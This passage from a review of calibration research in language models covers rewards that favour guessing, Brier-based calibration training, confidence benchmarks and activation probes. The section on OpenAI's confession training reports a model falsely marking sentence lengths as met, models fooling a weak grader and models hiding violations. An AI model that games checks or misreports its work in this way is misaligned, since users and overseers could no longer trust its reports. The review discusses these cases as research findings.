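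In a well-known example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares token probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, using histograms that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, and the later one was not. The comparison does not show which part of post-training caused the change. Nakkiran and colleagues narrow down the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: one with only pre-training, one also trained on example conversations with the same cross-entropy loss, and one trained further on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. The second version had also learned to act as an assistant, so learning that role does not by itself cause miscalibration.

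### Tests that reward guessing

Even a calibrated model makes things up. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no learnable pattern. They prove that a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. These errors are avoidable in principle, because a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything. The researchers therefore ask why models still guess confidently so often after post-training, which could teach them to say "I don't know".

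Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always being tested, mostly in ways that reward guessing. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and would have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. A model that guesses scores 64 on average with 36 errors, so it ranks above one that abstains and scores 60 with no errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric under which "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer containing invented facts.

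They doubt that new tests for hallucination will help while the main leaderboards reward guessing. Instead, they would add an instruction to the questions in existing tests, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected score is

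p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At t = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, the same guess is worth 0.2, and the model should answer. The right behaviour depends on the threshold, which is why they want the instructions to state it. An evaluator could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's errors fall as they should.

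In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Santosh Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". The paper shows that common tests reward guessing, but it does not measure how much of any model's overconfidence comes from those tests. Its argument depends on how closely training rewards follow the benchmarks' scoring, and developers can use rewards that differ from it.

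### A reward for being right and for knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the incentive view directly by changing the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

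reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, a model that states those probabilities as its confidence earns an average of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 90% confidence in the first answer would reduce its average reward to 0.27.

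The RLCR reward in effect gives the model the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose at every threshold at once. Multiplying all the scores at threshold t by 1 − t doesn't change when the model should answer, and makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If the model answers whenever q is above t, and t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its average score is q − q²/2 when it is right and −q²/2 when it is wrong. The RLCR rewards are exactly twice these averages.

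Training with a single threshold teaches a model less about its confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. When they told it not to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the model trained with RLCR. The comparison favours RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence as a number, but it suggests that learning when to abstain does not teach a model to judge how confident it should be.

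Not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for an honest confidence is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is about −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with confidence 0, earns 0. A model would therefore earn more on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers narrows this range but cannot eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so one point for a right answer is always enough to remove the incentive to answer wrongly.

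The researchers built a small task to show the failure. A model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and predicted the next draw. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, for an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of zero. With the Brier penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. The failure depends on the task, however. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

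The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For factual questions, the researchers trained on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For maths, they trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and averaged the results over three test sets. The table compares the pre-trained model, ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness, and RLCR. The last row adds a warm-up on 500 examples for which another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the analysis of uncertainty.

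| Questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None after pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Maths | None after pre-training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
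| Maths | RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

RLCR removed most of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The pre-trained model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, even though Nakkiran and colleagues found that similar models have well-calibrated sampling agreement. This difference would be expected if pre-training rewards good probabilities for text but does nothing to calibrate written percentages.

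The table only partly supports Damani and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. The ECE of stated confidence fell on the questions the model had trained for, but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on other subjects. On the trained questions, the model put nearly all its confidence ratings between 90% and 100%, so the improvement came from accuracy.

The reward accounts for most of the gain. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, which cut the number of tokens it wrote by more than half. The gain varied with the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.38 after ordinary training and 0.09 after RLCR, but with the newer Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.36 and 0.23.

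In a follow-up, *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) applied the reward to several answers at once. Given a patient's symptoms, their model might answer tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%, and training applies a Brier penalty to each figure. On a set of medical cases, its lists contained more correct diagnoses than repeated answers from a model trained to give one (a score of 0.77 against 0.65). But its first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, which suggests that rewarding a spread of answers can make the first one less accurate.

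### Rewarding honesty separately

RLCR adds the reward for answering well to the reward for being honest about the answer, and the failure of the logarithmic penalty shows how the two can conflict. OpenAI has tried separating them. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model can report a shortcut without reducing that reward.

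In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not keep to these lengths, but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess about a fifth of its violations. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the honesty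 reward.

This training does not use labels that show whether the model really complied. It assumes that a truthful account is easier to write and support with evidence than a false one that convinces the grader. That assumption is more plausible when the model is hiding a shortcut than when it holds a false belief. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty can lead a model to disclose what it is able to report, but a model that confidently holds a false belief does not recognize that it has an error to confess.

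### Better numbers or better self-knowledge

Critics can object to RLCR on similar grounds, since rewarding calibrated numbers may teach a model which numbers to write without teaching it anything about itself. A model with 62.1% accuracy could reach an ECE of zero by writing 62.1% every time, and its Brier score would be 0.235. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only a little better. OLMo-2's Brier score after RLCR was 0.24, about what a constant confidence would give, so most of its improvement in ECE probably came from lowering its average confidence.

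Damani and colleagues also tried a design closer to confessions. They took the model already trained for correctness and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, in earlier research, training GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence did not help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

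Supporters of the incentive view can reply that the Brier reward encourages more than confidence that is correct on average. In the earlier quiz example, contestants get 90% of famous dates right and 40% of obscure ones. A contestant who states 65% every time earns an average RLCR reward of 0.65², or about 0.42. One who states 90% for famous dates and 40% for obscure ones earns (0.9² + 0.4²)/2, or about 0.49. Training therefore pushes a model to use any information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The reward also depends on whether each answer was right, whereas the targets that Lin and colleagues used for GPT-3 were the same for every problem of a type.

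Some evidence suggests that RLCR models respond to this pressure. On HotpotQA, the model used the full range of confidence, and answers given with higher confidence were more accurate. Stated confidences varied more when Damani and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to the same question than when the model reassessed a single solution 16 times, so confidence depends partly on the solution being rated. The model's confidences in rival answers to one HotpotQA question added up to about 1, as they should when only one can be right. Weighting votes by stated confidence also made majority voting more accurate. The researchers suggest that a model that learns to answer and to rate its answers at the same time can use the same internal representations for both.

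The results do not clearly show that sharing those representations helps. A separate classifier, trained to predict which of the correctness-only model's solutions were right, reached an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on maths, compared with 0.69 and 0.67 for RLCR without the warm-up. The classifier saw only the question and the written solution, but it was not fully independent, because it started from the same pre-trained model. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers did slightly better than either, at 0.72, although its values were far too high to use as probabilities of being correct. RLCR may therefore have taught the model to express a signal that was already available. People who hold the incentive view can accept this, because they claim only that the reward determines whether a model reports what it can tell about its answers.

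## How well the stated confidence of current models matches their accuracy

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Xiong and colleagues tested several ways of asking chatbots for their confidence and found that the stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated. The paper also tests 15 newer models and finds differences that accuracy alone does not explain.

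### Fifteen models and a calibrated guesser

ConfidenceBench is a test of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions are private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone drops it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are calculations in which a single slip leads to a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for exact words from well-known books, or for facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model took the test three times and rated its confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. A volunteer took it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

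Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models scored worse than this. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Who answered | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
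|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
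| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but five others were better calibrated as measured by ECE. It tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the Brier score only because it got more questions right. Compared with giving every question the same confidence, Claude's ratings improved the Brier score by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040. The volunteer's ratings improved it by 0.103, more than any model's.

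The calibrated guesser is a harder standard to meet than it looks, because it scores well by being usually wrong and stating low confidence. A model that is right half of the time and always states 50% is also perfectly calibrated but gets a worse score of 0.25. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the guesser, but its ratings were better than a constant. The failure is clearer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose individual ratings, taken as probabilities, were no better than a single average figure. Flash-Lite put nearly all of its ratings either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its confidence had little relationship to its accuracy.

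On the unknowable questions, the stronger models stated about 25% confidence, the rate expected from guessing, but were right far more often. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the researchers intended, although the volunteer got only 28% of these questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Small differences between models mean little because there were only 50 questions of each kind, and repeating them three times does not broaden the sample.

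### Overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) used a larger and more varied set of about 6,300 questions and preregistered their analysis. Their 11 models are all older ones, from Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report average stated confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. The gap depends on how the six question sets are weighted, and with equal weights the averages are 80% and 73%. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

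| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from a law-school entrance exam | 86 | 59% | 84% |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | 52% | 69% |
| True/false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 751 | 53% | 61% |
| Science questions | 995 | 96% | 91% |
| Reading comprehension from the SAT | 173 | 94% | 82% |

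The difficulty of the logic problems depended on the model. Four models got at least 95% of them right, including o3, which was underconfident, with 97% accuracy and 82% confidence. GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. When the researchers supplied answers and told the model they were its own, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average confidence of 96%, although 52% of the answers were correct. On the same answers, o3 gave an average confidence of 54% and had an ECE of just 0.02.

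These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A model learns the sex of an American and an age that the person has already reached. It then predicts the age at death and states how likely the prediction is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For a predicted age k and a margin of r years, it is

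P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance of living from the given age to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at age i for someone who gets there. The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with an exact probability instead of a single right or wrong result. Even the best possible predictions would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average.

When the models predicted age at death to within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the real probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six others. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.04, compared with 0.15, and their confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48. Their estimates were also finer-grained,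 with about 61% of ratings being multiples of five, compared with 91% for the other models. Both groups predicted age at death about equally well, so greater accuracy cannot explain the difference.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. The check found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both Claude models were still well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

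### How much of the pattern is noise

People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Noise can produce the effect even in a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, but can tell which kind it faces only 75% of the time. Its accuracy is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% on the questions it judges easy and 60% on those it judges hard. If it states these figures as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But a researcher who sorts the questions by their real difficulty will find an average confidence of 75% on the easy questions and 65% on the hard ones, so the model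 will look underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on the hard ones.

This kind of noise leaves average confidence equal to average accuracy over all the questions, at 70% in the example. It can explain overconfidence on a test only if the test's questions are harder than those the model's confidence is suited to. Noise around a well-calibrated average would not produce the gap of almost 14 points on LifeEval, where the non-reasoning models' average confidence was 66.5% and the real probability was 52.8%.

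Difficulty is also easy to see in LifeEval, because the prompt states the margin. Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and about 1 means that it does not change with difficulty. The model in the example above would score 0.75. The non-reasoning models averaged 0.73, about what they would score if they had misjudged the difficulty of one question in four, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. These models seem to have made poor use of the stated margin. The reasoning models averaged 0.17, so there is much less of this rise in overconfidence to explain.

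### The leading models of late 2026

Developers' reports are of limited use for tracking calibration across model generations. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the check as illustrative rather than a full survey, and it predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

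Outside testers have tracked models' stated confidence on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. The hundred answers in the earlier worked example have an ECE of 5 points and a root-mean-square error of about 7.

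When Humanity's Last Exam first appeared, models answered fewer than 10% of its questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. Wikipedia's article on the exam lists results from May 2026 with lower errors, though these models are also no longer the latest. The last column shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed to be certain of every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
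|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |

Part of the improvement since the first results comes from higher accuracy, because a model that gets more answers right has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was hardly better calibrated than a model that is certain of every answer, despite its good result on ConfidenceBench. Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident throughout ConfidenceBench, had a calibration error of 46 with 34% accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam* in February 2026. Accuracy alone does not determine the error. The lowest error on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 20, for an entry with almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

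The way the organisers chose the questions also inflates these errors. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models had answered it wrongly or done no better than chance on it. If a calibrated model gives 60% confidence to 100 answers, about 40 of them will be wrong, and on an exam made up of only those questions the model would show 60% confidence and 0% accuracy. Newer models were not used in the selection, but the same questions tend to be hard for them too. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the errors, because a confident correct answer can then be counted as an overconfident error. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

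For the newest models, the Omniscience index measures calibration indirectly, using whether a model chooses to answer, not the confidence it states. The index comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics written for the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer counts as zero. Kalai and colleagues propose the same scoring for a confidence threshold of 50%.

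In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero on *AA-Omniscience*, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest score, 67, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has dropped questions that had become too easy. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline, or answer only partly, about 9%. If it had answered those 9% wrongly too, it would have scored 58. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered more than half wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer.

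Artificial Analysis calls that last share the hallucination rate, and it is only about 4% for two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon. Both usually decline to answer when they don't know, but a low rate can come from good self-knowledge or from a reluctance to answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest score on that version, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

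### Ways of asking for confidence

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) compared ways of measuring the confidence of two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and stated its confidence with each answer. In a separate request, it rated the probability that its answer was true. The researchers also had it answer each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the first.

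| Source of confidence | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Claude | ECE, DeepSeek | ECE, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Stated in a separate request | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three new answers | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| Average of first and third | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight, all three new answers repeated the mistake. In one case, the model gave the wrong origin for the ambulance every time. Averaging stated confidence with agreement seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Claude, but neither change was statistically reliable.

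With so few errors, one confidently wrong answer could lower either model's AUROC by up to about 0.12. Three extra answers also measure agreement only crudely, because they allow just four possible scores and produce many ties. Terranova and colleagues drew ten answers per question from smaller open models and found that agreement was better calibrated than stated percentages. The comparison by Meyer and colleagues therefore supports the claim that recent models can give useful ratings more strongly than the claim that agreement is a poor measure in general.

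The results also depended on the answer key. Automatic marking had counted some right answers as wrong, including one that said the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam singles titles, because the key listed ten. After Meyer and colleagues corrected these errors and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Claude's from 88% to 92%. But the researchers rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked right would have gone uncorrected.

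Small changes in wording changed the ratings of the same answers. The researchers reworded their request for the probability that each answer was right, and also asked for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The ratings changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If a user accepted only answers rated at 80% or more, the new wording would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer. Claude's AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one wording and 0.909 with the other, while rephrasing raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944.

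In a smaller test of longer text, DeepSeek wrote 100 statements about 20 people and rated its confidence in each. Its average confidence was 92% for the 83 statements that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted, so a reader would have had little warning of the false ones.

How well calibrated token probabilities are depends on when researchers read them. In the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.11 when the model only chose a letter, but 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probability in most of their comparisons, but their models reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it assigns a very high probability to the letter C, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

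### What readers make of it

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if they misread how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025) for the finding that users adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. Terranova and colleagues cite the same work for the risk that users overestimate a model's confidence even when it hedges. People may then act on wrong answers that sound certain or waste time checking correct ones that sound hesitant.

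Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to judge the confidence of hedged answers that GPT-5 mini had written at four levels of certainty. The midpoint between the readers' average lower and upper bounds was 50% in English, 58% in Italian and 47% in Japanese. Readers of different languages disagreed most about the weakest and strongest expressions, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the strongest ones than other readers did.

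Some of these differences may come from the phrases GPT-5 mini chose in each language rather than from the readers. The study may also understate how much readers disagree, because the researchers excluded annotators who gave a lower bound below 40% to a strong expression or an upper bound above 60% to a weak one. This removed three of the ten Hindi speakers and two of the ten Chinese speakers, but none of the English speakers. Such answers can be a sign of carelessness, but they can also come from readers who understand the phrase differently.

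Across the 23 open models in the study, calibration was also significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and language was still associated with calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A Japanese or Hindi speaker therefore gets hedges that are both harder to interpret and a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

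## Whether models hold an internal signal of correctness and report it

A model that states 90% confidence in a wrong answer may have no information that the answer is wrong, or it may have that information and fail to report it. Better reporting would help only in the second case. In the first, the model needs a search or a graded answer. Researchers therefore look for signs of correctness that don't depend on the model's stated confidence, then test whether the two agree.

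### Repeated answers

The best-known measure based on repeated answers is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect invented answers. The researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. Then

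H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

If all ten answers meant Canberra, H would be zero, however the model worded them. Without grouping by meaning, ten different wordings of "Canberra" would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, the same as ten different cities. Unlike sampling agreement, semantic entropy also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the four wrong answers named four different cities, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

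Like sampling agreement, semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats every time, since ten answers of "Sydney" also have zero entropy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore aimed their method at answers that vary arbitrarily between attempts, and did not try to catch mistakes that a model has learned from its training text.

### Reading and changing activations

A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces several thousand activations, or internal numbers, for every token. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

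score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

To train a probe, a researcher chooses the weights that best separate answers marked right from answers marked wrong, then tests the probe on new answers. If it works, the activations contain information about correctness, though the model may not use that information.

Activation steering tests what the model does use. The researcher averages the activations from cases of high confidence, subtracts the average from cases of low confidence, and adds some multiple α of the difference while the model is running:

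new activations = old activations + α × difference

If stated confidence rises and falls with α, the model's rating depends on something that lies along this direction.

A probe's weights also define a direction, but the best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it (steering). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for reading and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property.

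Sadeghi and Becker also used steering on the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. They took factual questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts and pushed its activations towards "unknown". Where the main wrong answer had recurred in at most two of the five other attempts, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Where it had recurred in four or five, the share rose by only 2 to 5 points. Errors that a model repeats therefore seem hard to prevent by steering too, at least with this direction.

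### How much the activations contain

The strongest result for an internal signal comes from Miao and Ungar (2026), *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They had small open models attempt each of a set of maths problems 50 times, without mentioning confidence. They applied a probe to the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, after they grouped similar problems, the probe's scores correlated at 0.80 with the share of successful attempts.

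Other probes have done much worse. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a probe read Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the model chose among four answers to an obscure factual question. The probe separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for ordinary token probability. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested six diffusion models, which write code by refining a whole draft at once. Probes found information about correctness in all six but did not consistently outperform the models' confidence.

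The type of question probably explains much of the difference. A set of maths problems runs from easy to very hard, and difficulty is largely common to all models, so a probe can predict success fairly well by detecting how hard a problem is. A question about an obscure fact gives fewer clues to its difficulty. Miao and Ungar also predicted an average over 50 attempts, which is less noisy than a single right or wrong answer. These probes support the optimistic view's claim that models contain information about their own correctness, but they give little reason to think that the activations hold a much better estimate than token probabilities already provide.

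### When a model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested two hypotheses about where a model's stated confidence rating comes from. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate the answer automatically as it finishes writing, store the result, and retrieve it on request. They ran the tests mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, using trivia questions.

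Their prompt contained, in order, a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot reflect the request that comes later. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must already have stored information relevant to confidence there.

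In the first experiment, the researchers steered the model with a direction built from 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the direction reflected differences in confidence, not accuracy. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering was most effective in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. It had no effect at the token after the line break or just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word.

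The second experiment, activation patching, tested whether the line break held enough information to restore a lost confidence rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest step. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer. Doing this at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing it one token later recovered none.

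The line break might still have held the content of the answer, which the model then used to work out its confidence. To test this, the researchers moved the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the disruption from inserting another question's activations cannot explain the whole result.

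Finally, they traced the route by preventing some tokens from drawing on others. The table shows how many ratings changed when they used a short prompt.

| Connection blocked | Ratings changed | Layers where the effect peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | none |

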